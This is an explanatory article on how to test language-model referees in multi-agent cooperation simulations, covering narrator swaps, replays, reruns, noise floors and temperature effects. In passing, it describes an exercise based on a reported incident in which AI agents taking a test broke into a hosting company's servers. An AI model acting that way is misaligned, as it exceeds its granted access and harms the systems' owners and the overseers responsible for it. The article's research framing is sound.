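# Testing language-model referees: narrator swaps, repeat runs and agreement with human referees

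## What a language-model referee does in a cooperation study

Researchers who study cooperation among AI agents often put several language models in a shared fictional setting, such as a village with a common fund or a workforce considering a strike, and record how often the agents help one another or hold back. The agents act by writing sentences, and in many studies another language model determines the consequences. Researchers call this model the game master, narrator, adjudicator or referee. It receives a description of what an agent attempts, rules on what the attempt achieves, and passes the result to the agents it concerns.

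The usual alternative is a classical game-theoretic model, in which the researcher sets out the payoff for every combination of choices in advance and agents can pick only from the listed moves. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, point out that this is a weakness when the modeller does not fully understand how individual choices combine into payoffs. They built Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind and Google Research, in which agents may attempt anything they can put into words and a referee called the game master, as in Dungeons and Dragons, decides what happens. This freedom makes cooperation harder to measure, because the result depends on the referee as well as on the agents.

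### One turn, step by step

In a made-up public-goods scene, four villagers, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov, hold ten coins each and may put any number of them into a box for buying seed. The harvest is worth twice the seed money, and the villagers split it equally. A villager who gives c coins when the box collects C in total ends with 10 − c + 2C/4 coins. Each coin in the box returns half a coin to the giver and two coins to the village as a whole. Each villager ends with 20 coins if all four give everything, and with 10 if nobody gives. The scene tests cooperation because a villager is tempted to give nothing while the other three give everything, which would leave that villager with 25.

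Concordia takes the players in a random order within each step. Ben has gone first and given all ten of his coins, and Ana is next.

At the start of Ana's turn, the game master updates its record of the world, which consists of a text memory and "grounded variables", quantities such as money that ordinary Python code can track. It then sends Ana an observation with the part that concerns her: it is evening, she holds ten coins, and Ben has filled his share and is still standing by the box.

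The language model that plays Ana now writes an attempted action, in which she drops six coins into the box, hides four in her hand, and announces that she has given all ten. None of this has happened in the village yet.

To resolve the attempt, the game master then assembles a description of the current state, adds Ana's attempt, and runs a chain of language-model calls that ends in an event statement, the sentence that determines what happened. Two event statements would be reasonable here. In one, Ana gives six coins, claims ten, and nobody notices. In the other, Ben sees the coins in her hand and tells the others.

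Whichever statement the model writes goes into the game master's memory, and the grounded variables change to match, so Ana now has four coins and the box has sixteen. Only players who the game master rules witnessed the event receive a new observation. The game master then checks whether any of its components signals that the episode should end. If none does, play continues.

At the end, the study converts the record into a score. Suppose Cleo and Dov, who have yet to act, each give ten coins if they believe everyone else gave in full, and nothing if they hear of a cheat. If Ana's trick goes unnoticed, the box collects 36 coins and the four villagers finish with a total of 76. If Ben catches her, the box stays at 16 and they finish with 56. On a scale from 0 for the worst joint total (40 coins) to 1 for the best (80), the village scores 0.9 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The agents'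 models, instructions and starting memories are the same in both cases, and so is Ana's attempt, so the difference in score comes entirely from the referee's ruling on whether Ben catches her.

### Where a ruling can move the result

If code counts the coins in that example, the referee's judgement doesn't affect the total. Much of what matters in cooperation is harder to count, and the referee has to decide whether a speech calms an angry crowd, a threat frightens the person who hears it, or a hasty repair to the village wall holds overnight. A referee that lets tricks and threats succeed rewards selfish play, and agents that see it succeed may adopt it on later turns. The same agents may look cooperative under a referee that punishes every trick.

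Control over information matters at least as much, because reputation and punishment can sustain cooperation only if agents learn who did what. In the seed-money scene, the two event statements give the same account of the coins and differ only in what Cleo and Dov find out.

The referee can also affect the outcome through timing. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a redesigned Concordia in which agents can act simultaneously, in turns, or asynchronously, and the game master may generate the order of turns. If the four villagers had given their coins simultaneously, Ben's discovery would have come too late to change that round. When a language model is used to judge whether the villagers have "reached an agreement" and close the episode, ending the scene one turn early can cut off a betrayal or a reconciliation.

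Finally, the referee may also do the scoring. A study can compute payoffs from a formula, as above, or have a language model read the outcome and assign a number, in which case a model's judgement affects both the rulings and the score. A referee's rulings affect everything the agents do afterwards, whereas a grader that only scores a finished transcript cannot change what they did. Findings about AI graders are therefore only indirect evidence about referees.

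The designer decides how much freedom a referee has at any of these points. Concordia's components mix Python code with language-model calls, and Vezhnevets and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that a designer can let the game master's model invent freely, hold it close to hard-coded limits, or choose anything in between. The right choice depends on the purpose. Someone evaluating agents wants balanced starting conditions and reproducible outcomes, while someone who wants a good story may prefer a referee that puts a satisfying plot ahead of procedural consistency. Because Concordia serves both purposes, a reader who knows only that a study used it can infer little about how strictly the referee's rulings followed any rules.

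### The same ruling again, and the right ruling

In the 2023 report Vezhnevets and colleagues write the game master's central operation as a random draw. With the time subscripts left out, it is:

e ~ p( · | f(z), a )

Here a is the attempted action, z is the state of the game master's components, and f is the function that formats this state as text. The language model p assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the event statement e is one sample from those probabilities.

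An experimenter can change four settings, all of which act through this line. The model version is the trained release that supplies p, and some providers update the release without changing its name. The prompt is the text the model receives, including its standing instructions and the description of the scene. Temperature is a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, so the most likely words are drawn more often at a low value and unlikely words are drawn more often at a high one. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and using the same seed should in principle reproduce the same draws.

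Because a ruling is a sample, it can vary from run to run. A referee is reliable if it rules the same way each time it faces the same attempt in the same state, and valid if its rulings are right. A referee that rules in all of 100 runs that nobody notices Ana's trick, although the scene puts Ben right beside her in good light, is perfectly reliable but has poor validity. A referee that exposes her in 60 of 100 runs is less reliable, but if an attentive neighbour really would catch such a trick about 60 per cent of the time, its rulings are right as a set. Variation between runs is therefore not in itself an error, since part of it may fairly represent luck.

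Researchers can test a referee's reliability just by running it more times, but to test its validity they need an outside standard, which depends on the type of ruling. For how many coins are in the box, the standard is the written rules. For something no rule covers, such as how sharp Ben's eyes are, the best available standard may be what competent human referees would decide. For simulations that aim to predict human behaviour, Vezhnevets and colleagues rank direct comparison with new data on real people above every other kind of evidence, including checks of robustness to wording and detail.

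### The Concordia Contest, a result from one model

The best-known cooperation result from this software comes from a competition at NeurIPS 2024, a large annual machine-learning conference. The organisers list a technical report on which agent designs lead to more cooperation among their goals on the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page. The foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page defines an agent as cooperatively intelligent to the extent that it can reach its own goals while also making the group better off, in many settings and with many different partners.

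Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the outcome. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The agents played in variations on five "substrates", the authors' word for a setting together with its rules:

- Reality Show, a series of mini-games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with discussion between them
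- Pub Coordination, in which friends with different favourites try to end up in the same pub
- Haggling, in which fruit merchants bargain over prices
- Labor Collective Action, in which workers choose between striking and earning the day's wage
- State Formation, in which two villages under threat from raiders negotiate an alliance and contribute to it

In some scenarios copies of the entrant's agent made up most of the population, and in others the agent was a visitor among characters the organisers had written. The evaluation used 14 scenarios that entrants had not seen.

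Every entrant's agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams supplied only the scaffolding, the code that organises an agent's memory and composes its prompts. Smith and colleagues rescaled each scenario's scores by their theoretical minimum and maximum, as in the seed-money example, and found a mean of 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline "rational agent". Scenarios that required agents to persuade, negotiate or discourage antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

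These measurements are of player agents, and none of them isolates the referee's effect. The standard error is small, but it reflects only the spread of scores under the contest's single-model setup, not the difference that another referee would make. The paper acknowledges this limit in its discussion of caveats: "we have only reported results with a single model due to compute constraints". It adds that the models sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, which limited what the contest could reveal about cooperation.

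The paper does not state which model acted as referee. The main text introduces Gemma 2 when describing how entrants' agents work. An appendix calls it the competition's official language model, and a reproducibility checklist lists access to it as the only specific computing requirement. The natural reading is that Gemma 2 9B also ran the game master.

The account of scoring has a similar gap. According to the appendix, each environment had a "language model-based reward model" that assigned scores based on the outcomes the game master generated. Elsewhere the authors describe scores as individual returns and rescale them using a known minimum and maximum for every scenario, which suggests that fixed payoff rules determined at least part of the score. They do not specify which part. The contest ran on version 1.8.9 of the public Concordia code, which should show how each substrate was scored.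 If code converted an agreed price into a payoff, the referee could affect a haggling score only through its narration, whereas a model that also assigned the number could have skewed the score a second time.

Fixing one model was still a sensible decision for a contest to find which of 25 scaffolds works best under common conditions. Smith and colleagues explain that it stopped teams with bigger budgets from buying an advantage, removed differences in model capability from the comparison between agents, and kept the competition open to more people. Gemma 2 also offered the best performance for its price among the models they considered.

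Even with a shared referee, the ranking may be biased. If the referee is equally harsh to everyone, all scores fall but the order of entrants stays the same. If it responds better to some styles of play, for example long and confident speeches, the ranking partly measures how well each agent suits that referee. The contest results can't distinguish these cases. Smith and colleagues found that the middle places depended on how results were combined. The entry SSCT_super_agent came third under Elo, the rating system used in chess, sixth under Copeland's voting rule, and joint first under another rule, ranked pairs. But all these methods use the same recorded games, so comparing them can't reveal bias in the rulings that shaped those games.

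One hint that the choice of model mattered comes from a survey after the contest, which twenty teams answered. Entrants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through and upset their performance baselines. The paper gives no figures and does not make clear whether the change affected the agents, the referee, the scoring or all of them. The complaint is weak evidence about referees, though it shows that entrants noticed a change of model in their scores.

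The score of 0.426 is more sensitive to the referee than the ranking is, because even a uniformly harsh referee would lower it. It also comes from agents running on a small 2024 model, so it doesn't show what current agents can do. Smith and colleagues attribute many of the failures, such as distraction from the task and selfish decisions, to limitations of the underlying language model. But if that model also ran the game master, some failures may have begun with a muddled event statement rather than with the agent responding to it. Testing this would require keeping the agents on Gemma 2 and changing only the referee.

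## Replaying old rulings and rerunning whole simulations

Concordia makes it easy to change only the referee, which it calls the game master. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe how a designer assembles the game master from components, just as they assemble each player. An experimenter can therefore do a narrator swap, which gives the game master a new language model and leaves the players as they were. The experimenter can then run a replay test, where the new referee rules on actions that players took in an earlier run, or a rerun test, where the simulation starts again and the players respond to what the new referee tells them.

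### What a replay measures

A replay needs a complete log of an earlier simulation. The procedure is short:

1. Take from the log every attempted action, the state of the world at that moment, and any random number that helped to decide the outcome.
2. Give the new referee each action with the same description of the state, in the original order.
3. Apply the original random number to the new ruling, and record whether the action now succeeds or fails.
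4. Divide the number of actions whose outcome has changed by the number of actions. The result is the flip rate.

The players take no part in a replay. Suppose that in the seed-money scene the original referee ruled that Ana's trick went unnoticed, and Cleo and Dov then gave ten coins each. A new referee rules on the same four actions and has Ben catch her. One outcome in four has changed, so the flip rate is 25 per cent. But the logged actions of Cleo and Dov still put twenty coins in the box, and the village still scores 0.9. The replay records the changed ruling but not the loss of trust that would have followed it.

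Reusing the random number prevents differences in luck from being counted as disagreement between referees. Suppose two referees both give an action a 70 per cent chance of success. If each rolls its own die, their outcomes will differ in 42 per cent of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), but if they share a roll, the outcomes will never differ. When each ruling sets a threshold on the same die, the expected flip rate for an action is the gap between the two chances of success, |p₁ − p₂|. Over many actions, the flip rate therefore measures the average size of that gap, and a harsh ruling on one action can't cancel a generous ruling on another.

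### Epstein's replay of 378 actions

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) ran this kind of replay on a tabletop exercise. He measured referees, whereas most of the other evidence in this section concerns simulated users or player agents.

The exercise is about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, act over six one-month turns. Epstein used nine games, one for each combination of three standards of evidence (what the actors accept as proof of the agents' intentions) and three dice seeds. Each game has 42 actions, for a total of 378. A fixed script supplied every action, so the players did not respond to rulings even in the original games.

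Each action comes with a stated chance of success, points for and against it, and the effects it will have if it works. The referee sets a difficulty and a modifier. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty, and the replay keeps the logged roll. Epstein varied who sets the two numbers, using methods from professional wargaming:

- Rigid: the rulebook decides, with no language model involved. The difficulty is round((100 − stated per cent) / 5) + 1. The modifier is the number of points for the action minus the number against, limited to plus or minus 3, with a further adjustment for the player's resources.
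- Semi-Rigid: a language model starts from the rulebook's result and may adjust it, giving its reasons.
- Free: a language model sets the difficulty from its own view of the action and treats the player's stated odds as one more claim.
- Panel: four language models (Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6) each rule as a Free referee would, without seeing one another's views, and the median of their implied odds decides.

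Opus 5, from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, also served as single referees under both Semi-Rigid and Free.

In Epstein's worked example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success and a 20-sided die shows 10. The rulebook sets the difficulty at 40 / 5 + 1 = 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. Gemini, ruling freely on the same action and roll, sets the difficulty at 12 and adds nothing, so the action fails. The player needed to roll at least 7 under the rulebook, a 70 per cent chance, and at least 12 under Gemini's ruling, a 45 per cent chance. The outcomes differ on any roll from 7 to 11, which is 25 per cent of rolls.

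The same conversion to odds applies to the panel's rulings. On one action, its members set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12, with modifiers of +3, +3, +9 and +6 respectively. The implied chances of success are 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent, with a median of 65. Comparing the difficulties alone would have made the members seem to disagree much more than they did.

Epstein did not hold everything constant in the replays. Opus ran partly through a bare API call, which sends only the referee's prompt, and partly inside an agent session with its own system prompt and tools. Gemini ran only through the bare call, so the two models can be compared fairly only on bare calls. For Free rulings, Epstein had to use Opus's contributions to the panel to make that comparison. Each referee was also given its own earlier rulings from the replay, rather than those in the log. A harsh ruling on the first turn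 could therefore influence the referee's later rulings, even though no player reacted to it.

Epstein later repeated four combinations of referee and method to measure how much each one's rulings varied when nothing had changed. He also used the logs to work out how the changed rulings would affect the exercise's published findings.

The experiment has serious limits. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Its only author, Epstein, founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy that built the exercise and could profit from wider use of these methods. All nine games use the same scenario. No human referees ruled on the actions, so the experiment can show that rulings disagree but not which one is right. Epstein did not record the exact model versions or the temperature, so the experiment can't be repeated exactly. The exercise was about evidence and access and had no cooperation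 rate to measure, so applying his numbers to cooperation studies is extrapolation.

### What a rerun measures

For a rerun, the experimenter keeps the players, scenario, starting state and scoring the same, and runs the whole simulation many times under each referee. Each run produces one cooperation score, and the estimate is the difference between the two referees' average scores. This difference includes the effects of how the players responded to the rulings, so in the seed-money scene it would include the fall from 0.9 to 0.4. It does not show which ruling caused the fall or which referee ruled better.

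One Concordia study shows where a rerun would help. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had language models play government institutions under three invented constitutions, and found that for most models the constitution affected corruption more than the choice of model did. They tried to keep the game master neutral by telling it only to react, but they say they cannot rule out that how it routes messages and resolves contested actions explains part of the finding. Their configuration table lists one model for the actors and another for the scoring, but no separate model for the game master.

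The nearest published examples of reruns come from benchmarks in which a language model plays a customer or other user whom an AI agent must serve. Like a referee, the simulated user writes text that the agent responds to, but it does not decide what the agent's actions achieve. The effect of changing the model that plays the user varies considerably between studies. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent earned a mean reward between 0.644 and 0.796 depending on which model played the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 as the user. *BizAgentBench* (2026) found only a small spread across four user conditions with a Qwen agent, averaging three runs in each.

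The final score can also stay the same when the simulator changes a lot. On one group of tasks in *UserProxyBench*, the agent's reward was 0.947 with each of two simulated users, but the benchmark's separate ratings of those users were 0.474 and 0.737. A rerun should therefore save the rulings as well as the cooperation scores.

*HAS-Bench* (2026) is the closest template for a cooperation study because it tests whether a comparison between conditions, rather than a single score, holds when a model is swapped. Its main claim is that agents do better with structured human participation than alone. To check this, the researchers ran 60 tasks and changed only the model that simulated the human, keeping the agent, starting states, setting and grader fixed. They repeated this for several agent models. The gain stayed positive for every pair of agent and simulator, but its size varied. A study of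 communication among villagers could use the same design, swapping the referee model instead of the simulated human.

### Crossing players with referees

If the players and referee run on the same model, a rerun that changes the model everywhere mixes the effect of changing the players with the effect of changing the referee. Running every player model under every referee model separates the two. The table gives invented cooperation scores for two models, A and B.

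| | Referee A | Referee B |
|---|---|---|
| Players on model A | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Players on model B | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A study that used the same model in every role would produce only the diagonal scores, 0.70 for model A and 0.60 for model B, so A would appear more cooperative. Across the whole table, both models average 0.60 as players. The apparent advantage came from the referee, since scores average 0.65 when A referees and 0.55 when B does.

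Players and referees that share a model also do better here, averaging 0.65 against 0.55 for mixed pairs. Two models are too few to show whether sharing a model helps in general or these particular pairs just happen to work well. A third model would help separate the two explanations. Smith and colleagues have results for only one model, so they can't fill in such a table for the Concordia Contest.

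*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports an exploratory experiment that shows how a crossed design can change the conclusion. The researchers trained one copy of a small agent with a 20-billion-parameter user simulator and another with a 120-billion-parameter one, then tested both copies with both simulators. After four rounds of training, the copy trained with the smaller simulator scored 3.9 points higher than the other copy when tested with that simulator, but 8.8 points lower when tested with the larger one. Which copy did better therefore depended on the simulator used for testing. The experiment supports using a crossed design, but it doesn't predict how large the effect would be for referees, because it used only one training run per copy and 34 test tasks, and each agent was paired with a simulator through training rather than by sharing the same model.

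### Scoring, seeds and the unit of analysis

The scorer has to stay the same when the referee changes. If one model does both jobs, replacing it changes both the rulings and the grading. S P and Kumaraguru used Gemini 3 Flash as a separate scorer for all their actor models, which avoids that problem.

Pairing the seeds makes the comparison more precise. Each run under the old referee has a matching run under the new one, with the same starting memories, turn order and dice, and the experimenter analyses the difference within each pair. The variance of that difference is Var(old) + Var(new) − 2 Cov(old, new), so pairing helps to the extent that paired results rise and fall together. Each dice roll should be tied to a particular player and turn, because if the rolls come from one continuous stream, a single extra roll under one referee shifts every later roll. Pairing can't remove all the randomness,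 though. S P and Kumaraguru seeded the draws that set their agents' dispositions and the timing of shocks, but the language models' own sampling still varied.

The experimenter also needs to pin the model versions of the players, referee and scorer. If a provider offers no dated release, the experimenter can alternate runs between the two referees so that an unannounced update affects both.

The unit of analysis should be the run, because everything in a run shares a history and one early betrayal can affect every later turn. If a study has N rulings in runs of m rulings each, and rulings within a run have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent rulings. For 378 rulings in games of 42, an assumed correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective number to 74. Epstein therefore resamples whole games, of which there are nine, to compute his main confidence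 intervals.

S P and Kumaraguru scored 28,112 transcript segments but report their results by run, with 8 to 12 runs for each combination of model and constitution. They advise other researchers to calculate uncertainty by run too. With ten runs per combination, one run changes the rate by ten percentage points. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, also count runs and use 30 for each condition.

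### Does a replay understate the referee's influence?

A critic could say that replay removes agents' responses to one another, which are what a cooperation study is about. The seed-money scene supports this objection, since the replay showed none of the fall in the village's score.

Epstein defends his choice by arguing that once two games diverge, the players face different situations and attempt different things. A changed outcome on turn five may then come from the referee's ruling on that turn or from an earlier ruling. He writes that the estimate "gets larger and harder to interpret at the same time". *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) shows this divergence in coding sessions with simulated users. Sessions with GPT-5.5 as the user often ran 1.5 to 2 times as long as sessions with Opus 4.7, because GPT-5.5 revealed its requirements more gradually, so many turns in the longer sessions have no counterpart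 in the shorter ones.

His argument holds for single rulings, but he goes too far in calling a comparison of whole games "not identified", meaning that no amount of data could isolate the effect. If the referee is the only planned difference between two sets of runs, any difference in average cooperation beyond chance is the referee's effect, however many reactions it passed through. The experimenter will need many runs to measure this total effect and can't tell which ruling started it. To find out whether a published cooperation rate depends on the referee, a researcher needs the total effect.

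Most of the difficulty also doesn't arise in Epstein's own games. A script supplied the actions, so a rerun under a new referee would have produced the same 378 attempts. The players' resources would have changed with the new rulings, whereas the replay kept the logged resource adjustments.

Contrary to the critic's assumption, reactions do not always enlarge the effect of a different ruling. A worker who fails to win over a colleague may try again the next day, and the strike may go ahead under either referee. Replaying the ruling would then show a flip, but rerunning the simulation would show no difference in the outcome. Evidence from player agents is mixed. When Ye and colleagues changed only the layout of the text describing an agent's personality, cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma changed by 76 percentage points with one model and by 1 point with another. The description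 stayed in the prompt throughout, so even the larger change does not show that interaction amplified a small early difference.

Replay can also make a new referee look harsher than it is, because the logged actions may suit the world the old referee described. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports a similar effect in the board game Diplomacy. An agent made its plans inside a language model's simulation of the game, and they succeeded less often when the researchers replayed its orders in the real game engine. The language model also had to predict what the opponents would do, so part of the gap reflects bad predictions rather than bad rulings.

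### Branching from a saved state

A compromise would keep the control of a replay but let the players react. The experimenter pauses a simulation just before a ruling and saves the agents' memories, the game master's memory, the grounded variables and the state of the random-number generator. The experimenter then runs copies from that point, some with the old referee's ruling and others with the new referee's. The old referee handles every later turn in all the copies, and the players respond freely. The difference in average cooperation between the two groups is the effect of that one ruling, including the players' reactions to it.

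None of the studies above has tried this proposal with a referee. Epstein says that a full answer for whole games needs further replays, but his list of planned experiments doesn't include one. The Diplomacy agent comes closest, since it uses a language model to predict the board after each of several candidate moves, but it does this to choose a move, not to test the simulator.

Branching takes a lot of computation because each saved state needs several continuations under each ruling to separate the ruling's effect from ordinary variation between runs. Even twenty original runs with three saved states each require 600 partial simulations if each state gets five continuations under each of the two rulings. These simulations are not independent, because they descend from only twenty runs. The branches also start from situations that the old referee's rulings produced. If a new referee would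 have led the village into a feud by the second turn, branches from a peaceful fifth turn can't show it.

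## Repeat runs, temperature and seeds

A narrator swap would change some rulings even if the new referee were identical to the old one. Each ruling is a random draw, so the same model with the same prompt and settings may expose Ana's trick in one run and miss it in the next. If 15 per cent of outcomes change when an experimenter replays a log under a new referee, the experimenter can't yet attribute the change to the new model, because the original referee might have changed 14 per cent on a second run.

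### How often a referee disagrees with itself

For a logged action whose dice roll is already fixed, p is the probability that the referee's ruling lets the action pass. It reflects how the referee's rulings vary from run to run, and it differs from the chance of success that a single ruling assigns to an action before anyone rolls the die.

Two independent runs disagree if the first passes the action and the second fails it, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. The chance of disagreement is therefore:

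2p(1 − p)

If a referee exposes Ana in 60 of 100 runs, about 48 per cent of pairs of runs would disagree, compared with 18 per cent for an action that passes nine times out of ten. The rate of disagreement cannot exceed 50 per cent.

The noise floor is the average of this quantity over all the logged actions. A floor of 16 per cent could come from a referee that is slightly inconsistent on every action, with p near 0.91, or from one that always rules the same way on 68 per cent of actions and is equally likely to rule either way on the rest. If the inconsistent rulings all concern whether cheats get caught, they could greatly affect a cooperation study, so the experimenter should keep the results for each action as well as the average.

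Two runs are enough to estimate how often the referee disagrees with itself on average, but they give only one comparison per action. More runs show which actions are close calls. If an action passes in seven runs out of ten, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree. Averaging the share of disagreeing pairs over all actions gives a steadier estimate of the floor.

### What a swap has to beat

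If a second referee passes the same action with probability q, the two referees disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), or p + q − 2pq. The mean of their two floors is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), or p + q − p² − q². Subtracting the mean from the disagreement leaves:

p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

Two referees with the same probabilities therefore disagree at a rate exactly equal to the mean of their floors, and any difference in their probabilities raises that rate. Epstein uses this mean as the benchmark for a swap.

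Squaring the difference makes moderate differences look small. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the referees disagree 34 per cent of the time, their floors are 18 and 42 per cent, and the excess over the mean floor is 4 points. Across a log, an excess of 4 points could mean that the referees' probabilities differ by 20 points on every action, or that they consistently give opposite rulings on 4 per cent of actions and match on the rest. If all the 20-point gaps ran in the same direction, the new referee's pass rate would be 20 percentage points lower, which could change a cooperation rate considerably. Experimenters should therefore compare pass rates as well as flip rates.

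A fixed rulebook always gives the same ruling, so its floor is zero and the benchmark is half the referee's floor. When Opus 5 ruled freely in Epstein's replay, it changed 12.4 per cent of the rulebook's outcomes. Half its floor is 7.9 per cent, so the excess is 4.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 to 8.3.

This excess can occur even when the referee's most common ruling is the same as the rulebook's. If the rules pass an action and the referee passes it in 80 per cent of runs, they disagree in 20 per cent. Half the floor is 16 per cent, which leaves an excess of 4 points.

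### Epstein's repeat runs

The following floors come from referees, in Epstein's repeats of four combinations of model and latitude. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

| Latitude | Opus 5, in an agent session | Gemini 3.1 Pro, by bare API call |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-Rigid | 2.9% (1.3 to 4.9) | 6.1% (3.7 to 8.5) |
| Free | 15.9% (12.6 to 18.9) | 13.5% (10.8 to 16.4) |
| Increase under Free | 13.0 points (9.5 to 16.4) | 7.4 points (3.4 to 11.6) |

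Opus changed more outcomes under Free in all nine games. Gemini did so in six games and tied in three. In a game of 42 actions, two runs of Opus would differ on about one outcome under Semi-Rigid and on nearly seven under Free. In a live simulation, players would then react to each difference.

The flip rate on shared dice reflects the average gap in odds between runs, so 15.9 per cent suggests that the chances of success two Free runs of Opus gave the same action differed by roughly 16 percentage points on average.

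Epstein ran the repeats six weeks after the original replays and had not pinned either model's version. If a provider changed its model in between, the pass probabilities changed too, and by the algebra above the measured floor is too high by the average squared change in those probabilities. This would make a swap between models look less important than it is.

Epstein started each Opus repeat twice by mistake, so there are three runs to compare as a partial check for changes in the model. Under Free, the three pairs of runs differed on 14.3, 16.1 and 17.0 per cent of outcomes. One of these pairs is the two runs made together, and even the lowest figure is close to the pooled floor, so a change in the model over six weeks can't explain most of the variation. The check is imperfect because each copy received some of the other's rulings. Gemini has no same-day pair, and Epstein reached it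 through a preview endpoint whose model could change, so its floor may include an unknown amount of drift.

The referee's prompt also changed between runs, because it included the referee's own earlier rulings. These floors therefore apply to repeats of a whole replay. To measure the variation in a single ruling, an experimenter would have to give the referee the same history every time.

Both models ran at their providers' default settings, and a lower temperature might have reduced the noise floors. Epstein calculates that a swap between the two models has to change more than 4.4 per cent of outcomes under Semi-Rigid, or 14.7 per cent under Free, to exceed the noise. He compared the models on bare API calls but repeated Opus only in the agent session, so these thresholds assume that Opus varies about as much in both settings.

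### Repeatability in AI graders

Researchers have done repeat runs with AI graders much more often than with AI referees. These studies are only indirect evidence about referees, but they show where noise tends to arise.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of two good answers on 29 tasks. Each model judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 86 per cent of a model's verdicts matched its own majority verdict on that task. The verdicts varied mainly on close calls. On the median task, 4 per cent of one model's verdicts and 6 per cent of the other's went against the majority, but each model had eight tasks where more than 20 per cent did.

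Leaving ties aside, Yagubyan's minority share of 14 per cent implies a noise floor of between 14 and 24 per cent. The floor can be higher than the minority share because two runs disagree when either one of them gives the minority verdict and the other doesn't. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so some of the changes in verdict may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

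The two models' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks, or 76 per cent. Each majority came from 50 trials, which averaged out most of the random variation, so the seven disagreements mainly reflect differences between the models. Seven disagreements are too few to estimate precisely how often such models differ, and both models came from the same company.

Stable averages can hide this kind of inconsistency. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran two Qwen3 models ten times each on 650 questions and scored how often their preferences changed when the answers swapped places. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score had a standard deviation of less than 0.003 between runs. Their measure mixes the effect of answer order with random variation, but a referee's overall pass rate could likewise stay nearly constant while different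 actions pass each time.

Other studies report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with what chance would produce given how common each verdict is. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each. On SummaC, a benchmark where the grader decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On 761 comparisons of chatbot conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 per cent of these comparisons.

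*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran graders at temperature 0 and found much higher repeatability than *Rating Roulette* did. Of the 21 graders in the full study, 17 judged the same items three to five times. Mean alpha was 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so temperature is only one possible reason for the gap.

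Epstein's floors can be converted to alpha using the share of actions each referee passed in its first run. Under Semi-Rigid, alpha is about 0.93 for Opus and 0.84 for Gemini. Under Free, it is about 0.59 for Opus and 0.70 for Gemini. By this rough comparison, a Free referee at default settings is much less repeatable than the average grader at temperature 0. But the tasks differ, and a very high or low dice roll settles some of Epstein's outcomes whatever the referee decides.

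### One draw at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 seems an easy way to remove the noise, because the language model then always takes the most likely next word. At any temperature T above 0, it raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to 1, and draws a word at random with those probabilities.

Suppose the referee decides Ana's case with a single word and, at temperature 1, gives "caught" a probability of 60 per cent and "unnoticed" 40 per cent. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled to add up to 1, so the chance of "caught" rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 per cent. At temperature 0, the referee always rules that Ben catches Ana.

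Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cuts the noise floor for this ruling from 48 per cent to zero, but the model's probabilities remain nearly even. The village scores 0.4 if Ben catches Ana and 0.9 if he doesn't, so its average at temperature 1 is 0.60. At temperature 0, Ben catches her in every run and the village always scores 0.4. A study that reported this score with no variation would appear very precise, even though the opposite ruling was nearly as probable.

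Temperature 0 can also exaggerate the effect of a narrator swap. If a second referee gives "caught" a probability of 45 per cent, the village averages 0.675 at temperature 1, which is 0.075 higher than under the first referee. At temperature 0, Ana always escapes under the second referee, and the difference grows to 0.5. Temperature 0 can also hide a difference, because referees that give "caught" probabilities of 95 and 55 per cent look identical.

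Real rulings are many words long, and the model chooses the likeliest word at each step, so the result need not be the likeliest ruling overall. For example, if the model has many ways to say that Ben notices and only one to say that nobody does, the first word of that one phrasing may be the likeliest, even though the phrasings in which Ben notices are more probable in total.

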